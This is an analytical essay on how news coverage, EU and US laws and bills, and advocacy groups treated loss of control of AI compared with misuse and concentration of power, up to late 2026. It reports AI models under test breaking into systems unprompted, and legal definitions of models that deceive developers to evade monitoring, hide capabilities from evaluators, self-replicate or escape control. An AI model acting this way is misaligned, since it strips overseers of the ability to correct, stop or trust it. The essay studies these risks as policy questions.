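*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same researchers' other study, covers 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The two studies share the same months, database and nearly all their search terms, so they are hardly independent. This time, though, the researchers sorted the coverage using the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk into seven broad categories. GPT-4o did better with these categories, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy against 300 summaries the researchers labelled by hand.

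Adding up the counts for the six countries gives these shares:

| Category | Share of articles | Where the three risks fall |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36% | Concentration of power, alongside jobs, inequality, the arts and pollution |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | Misuse, from weapons to plagiarism |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | Most of loss of control, alongside unreliable and opaque systems |
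| Misinformation | 19% | |
| Privacy and security | 15% | |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | Handing decisions over to AI, alongside emotional dependence on chatbots |

Misuse ranked second overall only because American outlets supplied almost two thirds of the articles. It ranked first in the United Kingdom, India, Australia and Israel.

Most of this misuse is nothing like an engineered plague, so its prominence is weaker support than it seems for the complaint that misuse has crowded out loss of control. The category includes propaganda, surveillance, scams, fake sexual images and cheating at school. Among American outlets, those on the right mentioned misuse most, in 43 percent of their articles. Allaham and colleagues quote worries in some of these articles that the government would "make AI woke". Outlets on the left worried about far-right propaganda and conspiracy theories, and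 very few of their articles mentioned terrorists getting advice on biological weapons.

The other two risks are harder to find. Concentration of power is one of six subjects in the largest category, so a story about a company seizing control of a country is counted with one about illustrators losing work. System safety includes AI that pursues its own goals, but also chatbots that make mistakes and AI with dangerous capabilities, even if the danger comes from a malicious user. The study publishes results only for the seven broad categories, so readers can't use them to compare loss of control with concentration of power. GPT-4o had descriptions of the narrower subjects, so researchers could make the comparison by running it again and recording those labels.

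The quotations from American outlets suggest what such a run might show. In coverage of system safety, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with flimsy guardrails. The study counts these subjects together, though they have little in common.

### A rough comparison

The 27-country study comes closer to allowing a comparison, because it had a separate category for concentrated power. GPT-4o found only 27 percent of the cases that the human coders had marked, and the researchers left the category out of their main results. But the appendix gives the counts for the 1,060 summaries sorted by hand.

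Coders marked 38 of these as existential risks. How that compares with the other two risks depends on which categories one adds together:

| What counts as a rival risk | Existential | Power | Misuse | Existential share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power; violence and extremism, including weapons | 38 | 22 | 12 | 53% |
| The same, plus authoritarian uses of AI and online crime | 38 | 37 | 23 | 39% |
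| The same, plus deception and political manipulation | 38 | 37 | 160 | 16% |

The middle row fits the dispute best because Nate Soares's complaint was about talk of bioweapons, not deepfakes of politicians. By that measure, existential risks got a larger share than misuse and about the same share as concentration of power.

The numbers are small, and the categories only roughly match the risks being compared. "Existential" means extinction or the collapse of civilisation because of AI, so it can include a war fought with AI as well as AI that escapes control. Some milder losses of control were put in other categories. For example, a warning that people might lose control of a financial system too complicated to understand was counted as an economic risk. The category for concentrated power includes ordinary complaints that a few companies dominate the market, as well as worries about tyranny.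 Still, these figures would be evidence that the press ignored loss of control in favour of the other two catastrophes only if a great deal had been misclassified.

These counts can also be compared with the example in the previous section, which left out misuse. Existential risks and concentration of power received 75 mentions between them, and 38 of those (51 percent) were of existential risks. The pessimist about control thought loss of control should get 62.5 percent, and the optimist thought it should get 12 percent. The pessimist would therefore say that loss of control got somewhat too little attention relative to concentration of power, and the optimist would say it got far too much.

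The pessimist would have a stronger complaint about the total. All three risks together, counted as in the middle row, made up 98 of the 1,060 summaries, or about 9 percent. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance of losing control of AI would hardly be content with nine tenths of the coverage going to other harms. But newspapers have good reason to report mostly on what has happened. Coverage of scams and dismissals gives readers something they can check and act on now, and it isn't obvious that a daily paper should cover risks in proportion to their danger.

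### Whether the leading newspapers were alarmist

A count of risks leaves out the good things journalists wrote about AI, so it cannot show how frightening the articles were. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied the overall tone of coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Three graduate students coded 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent.

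The most common complaint, in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI did not work very well. About 9 percent mentioned unforeseen risks or a technology escaping its makers' control. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five articles mentioned massive job losses. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and usually only when someone was criticising them as hype.

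Vicsek and colleagues also found that tone depended heavily on whom the journalists quoted. When everyone quoted had a stake in the product under discussion, 71 percent of articles were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent when no one quoted had a stake. Articles that quoted former employees or activists were mostly critical, though only eight quoted activists. Business people appeared in about three quarters of the sample. If journalists mostly call companies, and companies mostly talk about what their products can do, loss of control can go unreported without anybody deciding to play it down.

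The arrival of ChatGPT enormously increased coverage of AI and changed its tone somewhat. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. All three papers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Even so, Magalhães and Smit found that journalists treated AI's arrival as inevitable and its consequences as uncertain, rather than simply hyping the technology. Magalhães criticises this approach because he says it served the technology companies and left too little room for people who wanted to resist.

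That criticism matters especially for loss of control. A newspaper can print many warnings about AI and still present its development as inevitable. Readers would then learn that the danger exists, but not that people could decide against building the AI.

Other studies also found that existential risk was one theme among many. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a study of coverage in established American media, lists it as one of five recurring fears, alongside disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms and environmental costs. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed the social and economic effects of generative AI. For earlier coverage, the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found it largely positive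 and concerned with economics. The charge that the press was spreading panic about rogue AI is therefore poorly supported for the years before 2025. It may be true of particular articles and weeks, such as those after the extinction statement of 2023, which would not stand out in averages over two or three years.

### Six days in September

Loss of control was already in the news when Jacob Coxon resigned. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by models under test, which caused a stir and raised fears of models going rogue, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Meta reported a similar case in early August. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

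Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He announced his resignation on X on the evening of Tuesday, 8 September. He wrote that both companies were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his view that staff at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had, but thought they must build superintelligence first because no rival would be as careful.

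The reaction of people who had not resigned set this resignation apart from others. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. However, Nairobi Law Monthly reports that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about what they might soon develop into.

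Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. He said the developers carry on anyway because they have commercial reasons to and believe they are racing less responsible companies. According to Nolan, he also pointed to the summer's break-ins as evidence, since nobody had asked the models to hack anyone.

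By Wednesday the story had spread beyond technology news. PBS News Hour, an American public television programme, opened with it that evening and said Coxon feared that AI might advance beyond human control. It reported that his post had more than 70 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave 115 million the same day, and by Thursday Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million. Also on Wednesday, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board. Axios quotes him as expecting that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence without much better alignment, and that most of them could then die.

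Politicians responded within about two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on legislation to pause AI development, and arranged a briefing for senators the following week. In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg notes that no earlier warning from inside the industry had drawn such a quick response from both American parties.

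On Saturday, 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry needed to slow down. According to the Associated Press, he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. He also outlined a plan for companies and governments to keep increasingly capable models aligned. President Trump replied on Sunday, playing down the need for his administration to restrain AI development but accepting that some regulation was necessary.

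That week, Coxon, Hubinger, Christiano and Amodei all named AI that people could not control as the cause of the risk, whereas the 2023 statement on extinction had given no cause. The news reports covered a wider range of dangers. Axios explained "doom" as a catch-all, starting with people who use AI to make biological weapons before turning to machines that deceive their overseers. The Associated Press gave several paragraphs to criminals and state hackers, partly because Anthropic had just disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The AP also wrote that "no one knows" how reasonable the fears were.

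### Who said 10 percent

Some reports got details about Coxon and Hubinger wrong. The Associated Press report of 14 September attributes the 10 percent estimate to Coxon and refers to two former Anthropic safety researchers, apparently meaning him and Hubinger. But Coxon's opening post, which the Turkish outlet Harici reproduces, contains no estimate and describes his work as pretraining. The figure comes from Hubinger's reply, where he gives it as his personal view. Nolan describes Hubinger as a current employee, but *Shut It Down*, from the South African outlet Briefly News, also calls him a former one.

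The mistake changes the story. A former employee who says there is a 10 percent chance of extinction may be disaffected or brave. Saying the same about a product he still works on raises a different question, about why he stays, which Marks had tried to answer.

### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg counts at least four similar resignations or joint statements since 2023, several by people better known than Coxon. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about one million views in two days. Coxon's argument was not obviously new, but his audience was about 25 times the size of Leike's.

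Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against the industry in the meantime, largely because of data centres and electricity bills. A majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, so Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and Coxon resigned after it had turned. Lichtenberg's other explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can start almost by accident and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right.

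Both explanations are plausible, but they leave out other changes between February and September. Models had broken into real companies, and more than a thousand employees had signed a letter. Coxon's warning also drew a reply from Hubinger, which Axios credits with making the warning "vastly more explosive". Hubinger, the head of alignment at one of the richest AI companies, was agreeing with Coxon, who accused that company of recklessness. In the newspaper sample from 2021 and 2022, people with a stake in an AI product had nearly always appeared as sources of good news. With one very large event and several possible causes, there is no good way to tell how much each contributed. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, offers the simplest account, that "fear sells", but frightening warnings in February had drawn much less attention.

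Views on X are not press coverage either. A view records that a post appeared on somebody's screen, and one person can account for several. The 150 million views show that the story was unusually large compared with Leike's or Sharma's, but not how many people read it or whether it made them think about loss of control.

### Doubts in the press

Some journalists were tired of doomsday warnings about AI. A Fortune reporter who covers AI every day described Coxon's as "another doomsday AI post" that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That example is a fair reason for caution about insiders' timetables, but a weaker reason to dismiss Hubinger, who had given a probability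 over ten years and had said that present models were not the problem.

The demand for evidence was reasonable, because much of what Coxon offered was testimony about beliefs. It is news that people who build AI think it could kill everyone, but they could all be wrong, as Gary Marcus argued that same month. Marks's thread gave readers more to examine, since the break-ins had happened and the companies themselves had disclosed them. The break-ins showed that models will sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, but not that people would be unable to stop a more capable model, which the fear of extinction depends on.

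Others suspected marketing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps within weeks and at a valuation near $2 trillion, and warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". In answer to such suspicions, Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" its value.

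This answers the charge against Coxon fairly well, but Hubinger and Marks still worked there. Goedecke argues in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that such people are sincere, because researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s. That was long before anyone had an AI company to take public. Hubinger's post would also have been a strange advertisement, since prospective shareholders would read in it that the company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. A sincere warning may still help a share price, but a reader can learn little about whether the warning is true from either its sincerity or its effect on the price.

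### What one month does to a year's coverage

The coverage in September 2026 may not be enough to show that any neglect of loss of control in the press has ended. The earlier studies measured an average over almost three years, and a single month has a limited effect on such an average.

Suppose existential risks normally appear in 7.24 percent of articles about AI's harms, as in the 27-country study, and the figure jumps to 50 percent for one month. If every month has the same number of articles, the average for the year rises to only 10.8 percent. If that month has three times as many articles as each of the others, the average rises to about 16 percent. With the same number of articles every month, the figure would have to stay at 50 percent for more than six months to bring the year's average to 30 percent.

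## How laws and official reports treat the three risks

Loss of control has a firmer place in recent laws and bills than it had in newspapers before September 2026. Since 2025, lawmakers writing about advanced AI in the European Union, California and the US Congress have listed it alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, but have mostly left out concentration of power. These texts may nevertheless require little action.

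### How four texts define the risks

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies to companies that make the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. The code specifies four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of many people or of powerful decision-makers. Companies that follow the code must always assess all four, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

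The code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes, and MIRI has much the same worries.

Concentration of power has a much weaker position in the code. It is one of about twenty examples, along with environmental damage and hateful content, that companies consider when they look for further risks. A company can drop it after deciding, for instance, that the risk is not specific to the most capable models. Each company therefore judges whether its own product might give somebody, perhaps the company itself, too much power.

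California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. In their findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces with the rest of the law, legislators mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The definition that matters legally is narrower. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

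- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Only the item about weapons is plainly misuse. The item about evading control describes loss of control, and the one about unsupervised cyberattacks could cover either, since a criminal might launch an AI agent and stop watching it. A cyberattack by a hacker who supervises the AI closely seems to fall outside the definition, which would be a strange omission if misuse had received all the attention.

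The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) largely fills that gap. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it went to committee in July 2026. It copies most of California's definition but adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapons a model might help someone develop.

On the day SB 53 became law, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. Their bill covers a wider range of dangers. Its "adverse AI incidents" include loss of control, weaponisation by America's adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives its designers or operators. They also include a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". That is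 the closest any of the four texts comes to defining concentration of power as a harm, although the "and" might require all three to erode at once.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Companies must always assess it | Companies must always assess weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | An example for companies to consider |
| California's SB 53 | A model evades control, with mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Expert help with weapons, with the same level of harm | Not among the catastrophic risks |
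| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Seven kinds of departure from what people intended, plus scheming | Weaponisation by adversaries | Erosion of civil liberties and economic competition |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | As in California, but companies must also report harmless cases | As in California, plus cyber weapons | Not among the catastrophic risks |

### What officials mean by loss of control

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers any AI system that breaks its operators' rules or goes beyond the scope they intended, including a customer-service chatbot that grants a refund against company policy.

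Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a definition of loss of control that officials could use and found no agreement on one. Some writers think that only a superintelligence could escape control, while Stuart Russell thinks a "sufficiently capable machine" could. The EU code leaves open the possibility that people will regain control, but the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for governments, then defined loss of control as having no clear way back. Definitions from other industries did not help, since the term can mean a skid to a carmaker and a departure from the flight path to a pilot.

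Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example through human extinction. They separate a deviation from bounded loss of control using the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national.

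On this scale, the chatbot's refund is a deviation, and an incident that met California's thresholds would probably be bounded loss of control. The distinction matters for any claim about neglect because officials could spend a lot of time on "loss of control" and hardly any on AI that nobody can stop. Stix and colleagues also worry that if officials apply the term to minor failures, people will dismiss the serious cases as speculation.

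The scale also omits human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues considered too uncertain to place on it. If William MacAskill is right, most AI takeovers would leave humanity alive but permanently without power. That outcome would be as persistent as extinction, but it is unclear which of the three degrees it belongs to.

### A break-in that hurts nobody

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 make a useful test of these definitions, because apparently nobody was injured.

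Under California's SB 53, a developer must report loss of control to the state's Office of Emergency Services only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause requires a report, even if no one is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. That clause applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

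The July version of the FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident, with no minimum level of harm, but doesn't define the term. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a non-lawyer's commentary on the bill, takes it to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. That may be right, but a company could argue that it never lost control if its staff could switch the model off at any time. The company might also blame its staff, since ABC7 notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

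The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, had dropped the requirement of harm before the July incidents. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, that draft had no clause about deception.

Under the EU code, a company must also reassess its safety procedures if it judges that a "near miss" suggests the risks from its models are unacceptable. The break-ins would fit several of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's categories of loss of control, but the bill doesn't require anyone to report them. It uses the categories to specify what the Department of Energy should test for.

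These differences matter more for loss of control than for most dangers. If MIRI is right that developers may get only one try with a sufficiently powerful system, they will have to learn from harmless failures in weaker ones. Under a law that requires reports only after somebody is hurt, developers would not have to report most of that evidence.

### What could stop a release

The EU code imposes the same duties for loss of control as for biological weapons. For each, a company must set measurable tiers of danger, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimate when a future model will reach the next tier. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model until it has fixed the problem. Independent evaluators must usually test the model. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, such as concentration of power, a company may use looser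 criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

These duties are more demanding than anything in SB 53, but the company decides what level of risk is unacceptable. Enforcement also requires staff, and when the Commission published the code, the experts who had led the drafting urged it to expand the AI safety unit in its AI Office to 100 people.

Equal duties are also easier to fulfil for misuse than for loss of control. The code requires evaluators to match the skills of the people who might misuse a model, which they can do by hiring good hackers or biologists. For loss of control, evaluators must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them by hiding what it can do. They can't know how well they have succeeded, because a model that deceives them successfully looks the same as a safe one.

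California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. This last requirement directly addresses loss of control. But the law doesn't set a level of danger above which a company must withhold a model, so a company with a permissive framework can comply and still release almost any model.

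According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the July FRONTIER Act would add assessments by independent auditors. They would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the auditors and receive incident reports.

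Auditors applying this standard can disagree about the probability of disaster, and the same disagreement makes neglect hard to judge. Suppose an auditor expects a model to save 2,000 lives through better medicine, and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will cause a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 lives, fewer than the model would save, so it passes. Another auditor puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and expects 10,000 deaths, so the same model fails. Better tests might bring the two auditors closer together, but they could remain far apart on the probability of an event that has never happened.

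The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they take part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. But it wouldn't forbid them to deploy a system that does badly in the tests. The results would help the Department of Energy propose permanent rules and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Nationalisation might reduce the danger from companies racing one another, but it would also give one government control of the most powerful AI in the country.

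Congress has since moved towards letting the government stop a model directly. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that had appeared by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

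| | Status in December 2026 | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Published; companies choose whether to sign | The company's own finding that a risk is unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Law | The company's own published framework |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in September 2025 | Refusal to take part in federal tests |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposal | A government decision to block the model |
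| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Lack of government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A government decision to block the model |

The MONITOR Act is the strictest of the three about releases, because developers would need approval in advance. Hashim and colleagues write that this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the US government intervenes more than the existing statutes show. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

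The SAFE AI Act has the measures best suited to loss of control. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and allow the government to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of these measures would take 18 months to start. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks they can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would double about five times in those 18 months.

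The sponsors of the two newest proposals have both spoken about AI escaping its developers' control. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff warned of developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents" almost three months before he introduced the MONITOR Act. He added that he had heard about the existential threat for years but was not sure that everyone in Congress had. These statements are weak evidence about Congress as a whole, but they are consistent with a few members having known about loss of control long before it led to any bills.

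### Why concentration of power is mostly missing

Lawmakers may leave concentration of power out of AI laws because other laws already deal with it. Competition law restricts monopolies and mergers, and constitutions limit what presidents and parliaments can do. The EU code states that other EU laws complement it. An office that tests models for dangerous abilities may also be the wrong body to decide whether a company has become too powerful.

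This explains part of the absence, but the same reasoning would also have excluded misuse. Murder, hacking and making biological weapons were crimes long before 2025, and legislators still wrote them into AI laws. They had good reason to, because prosecuting someone after an epidemic cannot undo the deaths. Prosecution is even less useful against a tyrant who has already taken power and may control the courts.

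Ordinary law may also be poorly suited to the way AI companies could gain power. In 80,000 Hours' story about Apex AI, the president tries to block a merger, the standard remedy in competition law, but fails because the government relies on the company's technology for its economic forecasts.

The American texts' definitions of catastrophe make concentration of power hard to include. A government takeover might injure nobody and damage no property, in which case it would not meet the thresholds of SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Slow loss of control is also hard to include. In Critch and Russell's "production web", the damage builds up over many years, and it would be hard to find a single incident in which 50 people died. The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, requires a single incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June 2026 draft that preceded it did not, so that draft might have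 covered a disaster of this kind.

Both SB 53 and the July bill also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. California may have excluded these risks because a state has little power over the federal government. Congress has that power, but the FRONTIER Act keeps the exclusion. This leaves out the risk that a president lawfully uses AI to gain an unassailable advantage over opponents, and it may also leave out the risk that an army loses control of an AI system it lawfully deployed.

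### What readiness would require

Stix and colleagues think governments can prepare for loss of control without knowing exactly which abilities or aims would make an AI dangerous. They suggest asking where people will use any given system, what tools and connections it will have, and what it will be allowed to do with them. For example, an AI that schedules maintenance at a power station may need to read sensor data but not to open valves. In that case, nobody should give it access to the valves. If it does need access, a human could approve each use.

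The EU code treats some of the same things as sources of risk, including access to tools and the amount of human oversight. But the code and most of the duties in the American texts apply to model developers, while the power company makes the decision about the valves. A developer can warn customers against a dangerous arrangement, but it may not know how thousands of them have connected its model to their own machinery.

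Stix and colleagues expect competition to lead companies and governments to give AI more access over time, until society reaches what they call a state of vulnerability. In that state, an AI system would have, or be able to get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger completely. They recommend monitoring, limits on what AI systems can affect, rules about acceptable uses, and emergency plans that officials can activate quickly. Several of the American proposals would create the power to stop a model, but an emergency plan also needs people who will notice the problem in time and know how to run, for example, a power station without the AI.

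### What governments have agreed

Loss of control appeared in international texts well before 2026. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They distinguished deliberate misuse from unintended problems of control, and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They promised to cooperate on research and safety but accepted no binding limits on AI.

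The 2026 International AI Safety Report, guided by more than 100 independent experts, makes more cautious claims about loss of control than politicians have made recently. According to the Associated Press article on ABC7's website, the report found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It described the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous". The report came out in February, before the summer's break-ins, but the break-ins did not show that models could keep people from stopping them. The ambiguity makes it hard to accuse governments of giving loss of control less attention than it warrants, since their own advisers could not tell them how large the danger is.

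Agreements in November 2026 contained more promises than duties. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has made loss of control the main reason for the compact, which does not exist yet.

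The American and Chinese governments have used similar language. Xi Jinping warned in July 2026 of the need to keep AI from evading human control, according to ABC7. The Chinese account of his November meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen called for AI to stay "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

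Both governments now talk publicly about loss of control. This is significant because neither can restrain the other's companies and each has reason to fear an accident in the other's laboratories. But their phrase leaves open which humans should have control. A government could keep every AI system it owns under human control and use those systems to make itself impossible to remove.

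## How advocates describe the risk, and whether they have held back

Some of the proposals before legislators began with campaigners, who had to decide how to describe AI risk to busy people with no technical training. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI, which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills introduced by individual MPs rather than the government very rarely become law. But a campaign can also succeed by changing what lawmakers are willing to talk about, and then how it describes the risk matters more than whether one bill passes.

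### Lawmakers

ControlAI asks British lawmakers to sign its short *Campaign Statement*. The statement begins by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks Britain for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

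The text mentions extinction first and security second, and it does not name any of the three risks. Like the 2023 statement on extinction, it gives no cause, so a lawmaker could sign it believing that superintelligence is dangerous because a hostile state might steal it.

People who know the argument about loss of control will recognise it in the word "superintelligent". But ControlAI says most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks, so they have to learn the argument in a briefing. ControlAI (2026) says that it explains what is at stake "without mincing words", and that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. If the briefings are as direct as ControlAI says, lawmakers hear a much blunter account of the risk than the one they later sign.

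The group's newer Canadian campaign is more explicit. The first sentence of the Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligent systems that can compromise national security "autonomously" and "escape human oversight". Those words rule out the reading in which the danger comes from a thief. Canadian signatories also ask for an international ban on developing superintelligence, whereas the British ones ask only for regulation.

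In both countries ControlAI presents extinction as a national security issue. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) names Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as the leader of this effort in London. This framing is useful because governments already have departments for security threats and none for superintelligence. But "security threat" describes a hacker at least as well as an AI system that nobody can switch off, so the term doesn't single out loss of control.

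An amendment that Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help in March 2026 has the same ambiguity. The amendment, which eleven MPs co-sponsored, would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. It defines an emergency by its effects, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, so ministers could use the power against criminals as well as against a misaligned AI. Superintelligence appears separately, as a possible cause that ministers would have to consider in a report. This breadth is sensible for a legislator, since it may not be clear during an emergency which kind it is.

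### General readers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts loss of control first and does not soften its message. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. Its communications manager reported that several people had advised the institute to be more diplomatic and to save its credibility for when it was needed.

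MIRI gave three reasons for ignoring them. Plenty of other organisations were already building coalitions and making compromises, so there was room for one that spoke candidly. Audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them. And the measures MIRI wanted were so drastic that politicians would pass them only if they believed the alternative was death for people "including their children". MIRI accepted that some people might stop inviting it to things.

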